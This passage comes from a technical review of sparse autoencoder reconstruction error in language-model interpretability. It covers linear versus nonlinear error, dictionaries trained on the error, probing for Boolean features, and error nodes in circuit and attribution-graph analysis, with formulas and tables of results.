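The model's assumption that an SAE learns the most common features is also optimistic. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data. However, some independent evidence supports the view that linear error contains missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text for Gemma 2 9B left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and that this error was harder to predict linearly.

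### The dense term

Later work suggests that the dense term contains more than noise. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that latents active on a large share of tokens, which others had taken for training faults, often reflect something the model uses. Engels and colleagues suggested giving SAEs a "low-rank dense side channel", a small linear path alongside the sparse dictionary that carries whatever is always active but needs only a few directions.

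In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a linear side channel to a sparse autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. With 24 dimensions in the side channel, the number of dense latents fell by up to 84%, and the sparse latents did better in tests of how well they isolate known concepts. Removing the side channel's component from the activations multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, multiplied it by only 2.8. This gap is puzzling because Deng and colleagues describe the two sets of directions as nearly identical in geometry. It is possibly because a learned linear path need not be a clean projection, so subtracting its output may add to the activations as well as remove from them.

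The result shows that there is a dense component with a large effect on the model's computation. Ordinary SAEs represent much of this component, though inefficiently, through their dense latents, so it differs from the dense part of the error. A side channel could explain the fitted floor only if it lowered that floor.

### How the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues made several comparisons to show that linear and nonlinear error differ in kind. One of them uses the length of a vector as a sign of sparse structure. If an activation is a sum of features at right angles to one another, its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths. A linear probe can't square anything, but it can give each feature the weight $b_i = \mathbb{E}[w_i^2]/\mathbb{E}[w_i]$ and add up $b_i w_i$. For features that are either off or on at a fixed strength, this gives the squared length exactly. For strengths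 that vary it is approximate. With Poisson-distributed strengths of mean 1, the correlation is 0.90. (Engels and colleagues print 0.73, but their own formula gives 0.90.)

The squared length of a full activation was almost perfectly predictable in this way. The squared length of the linear error was notably more predictable than that of the nonlinear error, which Engels and colleagues take as evidence that nonlinear error is not a sparse sum of the model's features.

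They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error, using an original SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in length. The SAE trained on linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59%. To compare how interpretable the new latents were, they had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from texts that activate it. The model then used only that explanation to predict whether the latent was active on other texts. Across 1,000 random latents from each SAE, the latents for linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

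Both comparisons favour linear error by construction. Linear error is the activation multiplied by a matrix, so if the activation is a sparse sum of feature directions, the linear error is a sparse sum of the transformed directions, with the same strengths. It would have this structure even if the SAE had missed no features. A fairer test would delete known latents from a good SAE and compare the nonlinear error before and after.

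The 5-point interpretability gap is also small, and the score depends only weakly on dictionary quality. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, SAEs with frozen random parts scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. An audit of such metrics also found this score too noisy to choose reliably between single SAEs. The protocols are not identical, but a gap this small, measured on one SAE of each kind, is weak evidence that the two kinds differ in interpretability.

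The prediction of a large SAE's errors from a small SAE's errors improved when the length of the small SAE's nonlinear error was added as a second predictor, reducing the unexplained variance by up to 5%. This is consistent with nonlinear error being the part that remains as SAEs grow.

Engels and colleagues tested how each part of the error affects the model's output. They replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus only one part of the error, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. Although the two parts differ in kind, each recovered roughly as much as its size would predict, with linear error perhaps recovering slightly more. Leaving out the nonlinear error therefore hurts performance. But this test can't show whether the nonlinear error contains missing features or distortion, because adding it back would repair the activation in either case, by restoring the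 features or canceling the distortion.

### Gradient pursuit

If nonlinear error comes from the SAE, a better SAE should reduce it. The encoder is an obvious candidate for improvement, because it computes all latent values in a single step, without comparing the reconstruction to the activation. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that Lewis Smith had earlier tried on SAEs for a one-layer model.

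The search starts with no active latents, so the remainder is the whole activation. It repeats three steps until it has as many active latents as the original encoder used on that token:

1. Take the inner product of the remainder with every direction in the dictionary, and add the latent with the largest one.
2. Adjust the values of all latents chosen so far by one gradient step that reduces the squared error.
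3. Recompute the remainder.

In the example with features A, B and C, the activation is (3, 2.6, 0.8). Suppose the dictionary now has C's direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), as well. The search first adds A with value 3, then B with value 2.6, part of which comes from C. This leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 0.8). The remainder's inner product with C's direction is 0.64, so the search adds C with that value, and the squared error drops from 0.64 to 0.23. Further gradient steps would bring B and C to their true strengths.

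On the Gemma 2 9B SAEs with about 60 active latents, gradient pursuit reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues think gradient pursuit mainly fixes easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

This is some evidence against the view that nonlinear error is introduced error, since the encoder would be a natural place for it to arise. The view could still be right if the fault lies in the dictionary's directions, which training fitted to the simple encoder and the search could not change. The limit on active latents could also cause nonlinear error. If 80 features are active on a token and the SAE can use only 60 latents, it will leave some features out, and no linear map can express which ones, because that depends on how all the strengths compare. A higher limit would then reduce the error, while a wider dictionary or a better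 search under the same limit might not help much, which matches the measurements. If the limit is the cause, the nonlinear error would include features that the dictionary has learned but the SAE had no room to use on that token.

### Predicting the error from earlier parts of the model

Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the error with information from outside the SAE. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream one layer earlier and for the attention and MLP outputs that the model adds to it, again with 16,000 latents and about 60 active. They then used a linear map to predict the error of the layer 20 SAE from each of these SAEs' reconstructions. The earlier reconstructions explained 6 to 10% of the total error and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer 20 SAE's own reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but that figure is not very informative, because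 the definition of nonlinear error already contains the reconstruction.

Circuit studies could use this immediately, since it replaces a little of each unlabelled error with contributions from named latents elsewhere. It could also help show whether layers share structure that a single-layer SAE misses. By construction, a linear map of the layer-20 activation can predict almost none of the nonlinear error. If sparse latents fitted to an earlier site predict some of it, those latents contain information that the layer-20 SAE lost, and a dictionary covering several layers might keep it.

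But this result could arise without any feature being spread over layers. The residual stream changes only a little from one layer to the next, so an SAE for the previous layer is almost a second SAE for the same activation. Two SAEs with the same limit on active latents will leave out partly different features on a given token, so each one's reconstruction will help predict the other's error. A control would be to train a second SAE on layer 20 itself, from a different random start, and measure how much of the first one's nonlinear error it predicts. If that is also 4 to 14%, the earlier layers add nothing special. Even if the earlier layers predict more, the cause could be a feature that one layer computes and later layers only carry along. Finding no effect wouldn't rule out features spread over layers either, because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a feature that several layers build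 up together need not cause reconstruction error at any one of them.

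## Searching the error for concepts the dictionary missed

A linear map can predict part of the error, but this is only indirect evidence of missing features. Researchers have also searched the error for particular concepts, by training a second dictionary on it and by training classifiers to detect named properties in it. In theory, even a perfectly trained SAE leaves some features out, which gives some idea of what these searches should find.

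### Which features an optimal dictionary omits

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) studies an ideal SAE whose directions and latent values minimise the training loss exactly, with no encoder to introduce errors. The loss includes the penalty $2\lambda \sum_i z_i$, where $z_i$ are the latent values and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The latent values can't be negative, and every direction has length 1.

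Suppose a feature has strength $a$ and is at right angles to all others. A latent with value $z$ reduces the feature's share of the squared error from $a^2$ to $(a-z)^2$, but adds a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda z$. If $a$ is above $\lambda$, the best value is $a-\lambda$, which lowers the loss by $(a-\lambda)^2$. If $a$ is below $\lambda$, the best value is zero, so the feature stays in the error however large the dictionary is. Dorrell proves more generally that once a dictionary is locally optimal, another latent can lower the loss only if the error on some input is longer than $\lambda$.

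If the feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its latent reduces the average loss by $p(a-\lambda)^2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the reduction is 0.016 for a feature of strength 5 that appears on one token in 1,000, and 0.020 for a feature of strength 3 that appears on one token in 200. A dictionary with room for only one of them should therefore learn the weaker but more common feature. *Resurrecting the Salmon* reports that the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all.

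An existing latent can also change to cover part of a missing feature. Dorrell derives a condition that must hold if no such change is to improve the loss. Let $u$ be the missing feature's direction, $s$ its strength minus its average strength, $\sigma^2$ the variance of that strength, and $w$ the latent's direction. Then

$$-\,w\cdot u \;\in\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\,\big[\min s,\ \max s\big]$$

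where the minimum and maximum are over inputs on which the latent is off. Suppose the missing feature is either off or on at strength 5, is on for 1% of tokens, and takes both values while the latent is off. With λ = 1, it can then stay in the error as long as the cosine between its direction and the latent's is below about 0.2. If they overlap more, the latent will shift to cover part of it.

Hierarchies break the condition. If a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is, its strength is always zero while the dog latent is off. The interval then shrinks to a single point, and almost no angle between the two directions satisfies the condition, not even a right angle. The optimal dictionary therefore mixes some of the labrador direction into the dog latent. A looser dependence, such as a "yellow" feature that is strongest in daytime, breaks the condition only if the yellow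 direction points away from the daytime latent's direction. The error is therefore unlikely to contain all of a missing subcategory, because part of it will be in the reconstruction.

Dorrell tested the conditions on a GPT-2 small SAE trained on general web text. A related condition on pairs of latents held for all 14 million pairs tested on such text. On computer code, the SAE violated the condition on missing features, most clearly for latents that respond to whitespace in code but to formatting or single bytes in web text. The error on code therefore contained whitespace structure that would have been worth learning. This is evidence about an SAE on unfamiliar text, and the dictionary may still have been close to optimal for its training text.

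Curved or multi-dimensional features are a different problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that every reconstruction is a non-negative sum of a few directions and so lies in a cone. Two latents 60 degrees apart can reproduce a vector of length 1 halfway between them, but their values add up to 1.15, while a single latent aligned with the vector needs a value of only 1. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate latent for every direction in which data occur. In Dorrell's limit of very wide dictionaries, this splitting continues until each datapoint activates at most one latent, but a real dictionary runs out of latents long before that.

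### Missing latents without missing error

A feature can also disappear without appearing in the error. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed simple SAEs that have no sparsity penalty and use the same weights for encoding and decoding. They showed that when feature directions are arranged in certain regular ways, an optimal SAE learns the directions exactly but can still give the wrong strengths.

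In one example from Cui and colleagues, two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions along one dimension. The activation contains only the difference, 0.2, and the SAE gives the two latents the values 0.2 and 0, which they call feature shrinking. The reconstruction is perfect, so the error is zero and searching it cannot reveal the second feature. A single feature of strength 0.2 would have produced the same activation, so the SAE had no information to separate the two cases.

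Their example of feature vanishing has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The encoder sets the latents to 0.3, 0 and 0. This leaves an error with a quarter of the activation's squared length, although the dictionary has a direction for every feature. Latent values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would reproduce the activation exactly, so a better encoder could remove the error without any new latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes one alternative, MP-SAE, which computes latent values over several steps because a single encoder pass may miss correlated concepts.

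Cui and colleagues prove exact recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together. Outside that limit, the size of the error is a poor measure of how many features the latents have missed.

### Training a second dictionary on the error

One way to find features in the error is to train another SAE to predict it. This is a form of boosting, in which each new model learns what the previous ones missed. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes building a chain of SAEs this way to reduce duplication, since SAEs that start from different random weights learn many of the same features.

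Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, applied the idea to specialised text. They trained a general SAE on educational web pages, froze it, and trained a second SAE on about a billion tokens from one domain. The second SAE reads the original activation and predicts the first one's error. It has only 1,024 latents, about five of which are active on each token, and its decoder has no constant term, so it adds nothing when none of its latents is active. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. For layer 24 of Qwen 2.5 7B, the results were:

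| Text | Variance explained, first SAE | Variance explained, both SAEs | Share of the error removed | Model's loss, first SAE | Model's loss, both SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 34% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 50% | 4.72 | 2.06 |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 26% | 2.46 | 2.28 |

On Japanese text, explained variance rose from 34.8% to 69.5%. A public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B also improved in all three domains in the table, though much less on Russian.

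Many of the new latents have a clear topic. One, for example, responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, while the closest latents in the general SAE respond to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. The new latents also scored higher on an automated interpretability test (0.75 against 0.67). However, Koriagin and colleagues tested them on chemistry text and the old ones on general web pages, and latents may be easier to describe on narrower text.

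These results show that the error can contain missing features when the text differs from the SAE's training data. They are weaker evidence about the error on ordinary text. On general web pages, the first SAE explained 71.9% of the variance, and adding the chemistry, Russian and UN SAEs barely changed that. On Russian and chemistry text, the first SAE and the one for that domain together also explained about 72%. The second SAE therefore reduced the error on unfamiliar text to roughly its level on ordinary text, but didn't remove whatever causes the error that remains.

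Training on the error was not essential either. Koriagin and colleagues also tried adding 1,024 new latents to the general SAE and training only those. This explained slightly more variance on chemistry (72.6%) and Russian (74.1%) than training on the error did, but it used more active latents and did slightly worse on general text. The extra latents and the domain text probably account for most of the improvement.

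The evidence on ordinary text is mixed. The dictionaries that Engels and colleagues trained on the linear and nonlinear error each explained over 40% of their target. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained a second SAE on the error of an OpenLLaMA-3B SAE as a control, and it reportedly brought no significant improvement. Claflin's main method predicts the error from the first SAE's latents, using a linear part and a part that multiplies pairs of latents. It reduced the error by 23%, and the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. The linear part is equivalent to changing the latents' output directions, so most of this gain doesn't require new latents. For this comparison, Claflin also kept only the 250 strongest latents on each token, which probably increased the error available to correct.

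*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) cites a result by Mencattini and colleagues that, at a fixed sparsity, a dictionary can reconstruct better by letting single latents respond to several unrelated things. A smaller error alone therefore doesn't show that a second dictionary has found real features, and researchers still have to test its latents by intervention.

### Specialised dictionaries and a test on behaviour

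Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) ran such a test in *Decoding Dark Matter*, but they did not train their dictionaries on the error. They started from a few examples of a topic, retrieved similar passages from a large corpus, and fine-tuned a general SAE on those passages. They did this because capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens may otherwise require a dictionary with a billion latents, according to an estimate they took from Templeton and colleagues.

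Their main test uses short professional biographies. A classifier reads the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and predicts whether the person is a professor or a nurse. All the professors in its training data are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier learns to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues then ablated the latents most responsible for this and measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession:

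| Dictionary used for the edit | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | – |
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth of its latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth of its latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

The specialised SAEs had 908 latents active above a small threshold, against 602 for the general ones. Removing the right latents changed the classifier's behaviour as expected, which is much stronger evidence than a rise in explained variance. Muhamed and colleagues report that the new latents also account for some of the effect that the general SAEs left in error nodes. But retraining the classifier after the edit nearly closed the gap between the full-sized dictionaries, so the general SAEs had missed nothing essential to this task. The specialised SAEs kept a large advantage after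 retraining only when the dictionaries were small. The researchers also tuned the number of latents to ablate on labelled data that included all four combinations, so the accuracies are close to the best this kind of edit can achieve.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss so that rare concepts count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which is why a feature's frequency $p$ matters so much. They replaced the average over $N$ examples with a tilted loss:

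$$\frac{1}{t}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\Big)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$. For a very large $t$ this approaches the loss on the worst example, however rare that example is. On physics text, the latents of SAEs fine-tuned in this way covered more of the rare words and were easier to explain. Specialised SAEs trained on the average loss also covered more rare words than the baseline, but their latents were no easier to explain.

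### Why Boolean combinations might be in the error

A linear probe is a quicker way to search for a property that a researcher can name in advance. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{property} \mid v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot v + b)}}$$

Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

In a preliminary project that also studied error nodes in a circuit, Tim Hua used such probes to test whether the error contains "derived" features, meaning Boolean functions of more basic ones. An example is the exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two properties, A and B, holds. If the model has only directions for A and B, a linear probe can't read their XOR reliably, because no straight line separates the cases "A only" and "B only" from "neither" and "both". If there is also a direction for "A and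 B", a probe can compute the XOR as A + B − 2(A and B).

Hänni and colleagues gave a reason to expect such directions. They showed mathematically that an MLP with random weights can compute the AND of arbitrary pairs of features and store each result in a direction almost at right angles to the original two. A model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, far more than the number of latents in most SAEs. Each combination is also rare. If two independent features are each active on 1% of tokens, both are active on only one token in 10,000. If the model also stores these combinations weakly, an optimal dictionary would leave them out. Hua hypothesized that they end up in the error and that the model uses them.

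### The Alice and Bob experiment

Hua tested this on layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 latents. The texts were short statements by Alice or Bob about whether a city is in a certain country, such as Bob claiming that Krasnodar is not in Russia. Each statement has three basic properties: whether Alice is the speaker, whether it contains the word "not", and whether it is true. These give three pairwise XORs, such as "Alice is the speaker or the statement is true, but not both". Hua trained probes for all six on the residual stream, the reconstruction and the error at the last token.

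The XORs were easier to detect in the error than in the reconstruction, as the hypothesis predicted. But detection accuracy was also very high on the reconstruction, so the XORs were not only in the error. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, suggested to Hua a simpler explanation, that the SAE does not learn arbitrary XORs because they are directions with no sensible meaning. On this view, they may be by-products of nonlinear layers that the model never uses.

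Probes detected even the basic properties better in the error than in the reconstruction or the full residual stream. This is strange because the SAE computes its error from the residual stream alone, so the error can't contain information that the residual stream lacks. Hua considered whether the probes did better because the error excluded irrelevant latents that would otherwise act as noise, and tested this by adding the six latents most relevant to a property back to the error. Probes on the resulting vector did not clearly outperform probes on the residual stream.

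The likely cause was that Hua had trained the probes with AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, at its default settings. AdamW changes each weight by roughly the same amount per step whether the inputs are large or small, so a given learning rate has a bigger effect on a probe that reads longer vectors. The error vectors were about half as long as the activations and reconstructions, so using the same settings for all three made the comparison unfair.

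Hua then used logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which limits the sum of the squared weights. This method has a single best solution, so the result depends much less on the optimiser, although the strength of the penalty still matters. On a wider collection of datasets assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues, probes trained with AdamW had again been more accurate on the error than on the residual stream. With logistic regression, accuracy rose in every case and probes on the error no longer did better. Hua called the results inconclusive and advised scepticism about all the AdamW probes, including those for the XORs.

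### From detecting a property to showing its use

Even a well-trained probe can find an XOR in the error that the model didn't compute, because the SAE's own threshold can create one. Suppose two features of strength 1 share a direction, so the activation along it is 0, 1 or 2, and the latent for this direction has a threshold of 1.5. The latent outputs 2 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. The error is then 1 when exactly one feature is active and 0 otherwise, which is their XOR. If the four cases are equally common, a linear probe on the activation or the reconstruction gets at most 75% right, while a probe on the error gets 100%. A probe that works on the error should therefore also work on the original activation before we conclude that the model computed the XOR.

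If it works on both, the activation contains the information in linear form, but later layers may not use it. Hua tried one relevant intervention, moving the model's activations along the directions of truth probes trained with AdamW to make the model more or less likely to call a statement true. The direction from the error steered the model less well than the others. This is weak evidence, because the probes were poorly tuned and a direction that detects truth well may not steer the model well. The intervention also tested only truth, which is a basic property, and not the XORs. To test those, an experimenter would have to remove only the XOR direction from the error, then check that the model's answers change on tasks that depend on the XOR and stay the same on tasks that depend only on the basic properties.

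## Error terms as nodes in a circuit

Probes start from a named property, while circuit studies start from a behaviour, such as choosing the right form of a verb, and trace which parts of the model produce it. These studies treat the model's computation as a graph, in which each node is a quantity the model computes and each edge means that one node depends on another. A circuit is a part of this graph that accounts for the behaviour on one task.

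Neurons make poor nodes because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use SAE latents instead. But a graph made only of SAE latents would describe a different model, one whose activations had been replaced by their SAE reconstructions. To keep the graph exact, researchers also include each SAE's reconstruction error as an error node at every token position.

### Finding the important nodes

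In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built graphs of this kind for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. They used separate SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Pythia-70M has six layers, so with one more SAE for the embeddings it has 19, each with about 33,000 latents. Every token position therefore has over 600,000 latents and 19 error nodes.

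The method starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. In the simplest case the clean prompt is "The teacher" and the patch prompt is "The teachers". The answer metric $m$ is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is", so it is low for the first prompt and high for the second. Activation patching runs the model on the clean prompt, gives one node $a$ the value it had on the patch prompt, and lets the later layers run. The change in the metric is the node's indirect effect:

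$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(\text{clean} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}) - m(\text{clean})$$

This takes a separate run for every node, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient of the metric, which is its rate of change with respect to the node:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}} \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

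Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. It assumes that the metric is a straight line between the two values. Integrated gradients drops that assumption by averaging the gradient at $N$ points between them:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\,\big|_{\frac{k}{N}a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\frac{k}{N})a_{\text{patch}}}\Big) \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

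Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$ for integrated gradients. They found that attribution patching estimated effects accurately for most latents and error nodes, but underestimated them for the first MLP and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much more accurate.

The gradient estimates depend on a technical choice. If the program recomputes the error as the activation minus the reconstruction whenever a latent changes, the error cancels every change and all latents score zero. Marks and colleagues explain in the 2024 version of the paper that they therefore hold the error constant while varying a latent. With this choice, the attribution patching scores at one site add up exactly. If $x$ is the activation at that site, $f_i$ are the latents' values, $v_i$ their directions and $\epsilon$ the error, and Δ is the difference between the patch and clean values, then

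$$\sum_i (\nabla_x m \cdot v_i)\,\Delta f_i + \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta\epsilon = \nabla_x m \cdot \Delta x$$

The right-hand side is the score of the whole activation, so the error node's score is the part of it that the latents do not account for.

### A worked example

Suppose one SAE latent responds mainly to plural nouns, and the error has a component along this latent's direction. Call the latent's value $p$ and the error's component $e$, and suppose later layers turn them into the metric $m = (p+e)^2/4 - 3$. For "The teacher", $p = 1$ and $e = 1$, so $m = -2$ and the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". For "The teachers", $p = 4$ and $e = 2$, so $m = 6$ and the model gives "are" the higher probability.

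| Node | Clean value | Patch value | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | 1 | 4 | 5.25 | 3 | 5.48 |
| Error | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1 | 1.28 |

Attribution patching underestimates the latent's effect because the metric gets steeper as $p$ grows. The exact effects of changing each node alone add up to 6.5, but changing both together raises the metric by 8. The remaining 1.5 depends on both nodes changing, so the error has no single correct share of the total.

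Edges get scores in a similar way. For an upstream node $u$ and a downstream node $d$, the score multiplies the change in $u$ by its effect on $d$ and by the effect of $d$ on the metric:

$$\nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

At the clean prompt, the metric rises by 1 per unit of $p$. If a latent in the embedding rises by 2 between the prompts, and each unit of that rise increases $p$ by 1.2, the edge from the latent to $p$ scores $2 \times 1.2 \times 1 = 2.4$. For an edge from one layer's residual stream to the next, Marks and colleagues subtract the effects that pass through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Error nodes can be at either end of an edge.

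The researchers average the scores over many prompt pairs and keep the nodes and edges whose scores exceed chosen thresholds, whether positive or negative. To test the resulting circuit $C$, they replace every node outside it with its average value at that position in the dataset (mean ablation) and compute the faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(M)$ is the metric of the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric with every node mean-ablated. In the example, the averages are $p = 2.5$ and $e = 1.5$, which give $m(\varnothing) = 1$. On the plural prompt, a circuit that keeps only the latent has a metric of 4.56 and a faithfulness of 0.71. A circuit that keeps only the error has a metric of 2.06 and a faithfulness of 0.21. If $m(M)$ and $m(\varnothing)$ are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and faithfulness can take extreme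 values.

### Removing the error nodes

Marks and colleagues applied the method to four kinds of subject-verb agreement, including sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where another noun stands between the subject and its verb. They ignored the first third of each circuit when measuring faithfulness, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words that may not appear in the test sentences. About 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 50,000 in Gemma 2 2B.

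The comparison favours the SAE circuits, because an error node counts as one node but holds a whole vector. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without the error nodes. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes lowered faithfulness moderately. Removing those of the residual stream as well "severely disrupts the model", and even very large circuits could not make up for the loss. They show these results as curves and give no exact figures, but the quality measurements in the 2024 version point the same way. These come from substitution tests on one Pythia activation at a time:

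| Site of the SAE | Variance left in the error | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |
| MLP output | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Attention output | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |

The attention SAEs leave the largest share of variance unexplained but do the least damage, probably because an attention module's output is a single addition to the residual stream, and everything that earlier layers wrote bypasses the module. A residual-stream SAE reconstructs the entire state at that position, so whatever it loses is gone for all later layers. These losses can also compound, so if 17 residual-stream SAEs in a row each lost a tenth of some signal, about a sixth of it would remain.

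The errors alone aren't enough for the task, however. Marks and colleagues also ablated the circuit's nodes while keeping the rest of the model. Removing only a few eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error nodes left in place. Agreement seems to depend on both the residual-stream errors and a small number of latents.

People can only partly interpret the resulting circuits. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Pythia and Gemma both detect whether the subject is singular or plural, detect where the clause starts and ends, carry the subject's number to the last word of the clause, and promote the matching verb form. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues studied circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each circuit has a faithfulness of 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's performance, and some of its nodes are error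 terms.

An incomplete circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues inspected the 67 latents in the profession classifier's circuit and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Ablating those 55 greatly reduced the classifier's reliance on gender, although nobody had explained the error nodes. Muhamed and colleagues used this gender edit to compare dictionaries.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

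Marks and colleagues noticed in 2024 that circuits from better SAEs assigned less of the total effect to error nodes, and suggested using this share as a measure of SAE quality. Anthropic's circuit work includes measurements of this kind, although for a different sort of dictionary. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. In their cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

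$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, $a^{\ell}$ contains the values of the latents that read it, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared prediction error summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

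Putting the predictions in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model. On text where the 18-layer model was right but less than 80% confident, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's half of the time. Its errors compound from layer to layer, so Ameisen and colleagues don't use it to explain particular answers. For each prompt they build a local replacement model, which adds the missing part of each MLP output back as a fixed vector:

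$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}$$

They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces every activation and output exactly.

With these quantities fixed, the input to each latent before its threshold is a sum of contributions from earlier latents, token embeddings and error nodes. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which builds similar graphs from transcoders, computes the edge from an error node as the error vector multiplied by the gradient of the target. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 2.5 and receives 2.2 from other latents and 0.8 from an error node. The error provides 27% of the input, but the latent would be off without it.

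Researchers can trace influence out of an error node, but they can't explain what produced it. The original MLP computed the missing vector from earlier activations, but the graph replaces the MLP with latents, and none of them describes how this vector depends on the MLP's input. Error nodes therefore have no incoming edges and, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, "pop out of nowhere", so tracing backward stops there. Marks and colleagues keep the original MLPs and can take gradients through them, so their circuits do have edges into error nodes. Such an edge shows that an earlier latent affects the error, but it doesn't identify what in the error changed.

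As with an SAE, adding the error back guarantees the exact match, so the match is not evidence that the two models work alike. If an experimenter changes a latent, the original model would produce new errors, but the local model keeps the old ones. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. The effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch grew considerably over further layers.

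### How much influence starts at error nodes

To measure the errors' share, Ameisen and colleagues replace all edge weights by their absolute values (or set the negative ones to zero) and scale them so that the inputs to each node sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these weights, the influence along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Two scores measure how much a circuit depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, with more weight given to nodes that influence the answer more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that traces back to the input tokens rather than to error nodes.

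| Study and dictionary | Prompts | Completeness | Replacement | Influence starting at errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer | 1 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Ameisen and colleagues, one transcoder per layer | 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, latents chosen layer by layer | 100 | 0.894 | 0.577 | 42% |
| *Cross-Layer TopK*, latents chosen across layers | 100 | 0.902 | 0.617 | 38% |
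| *CLT-Forge*, GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B | – | about 0.95 | about 0.8 | about 20% |

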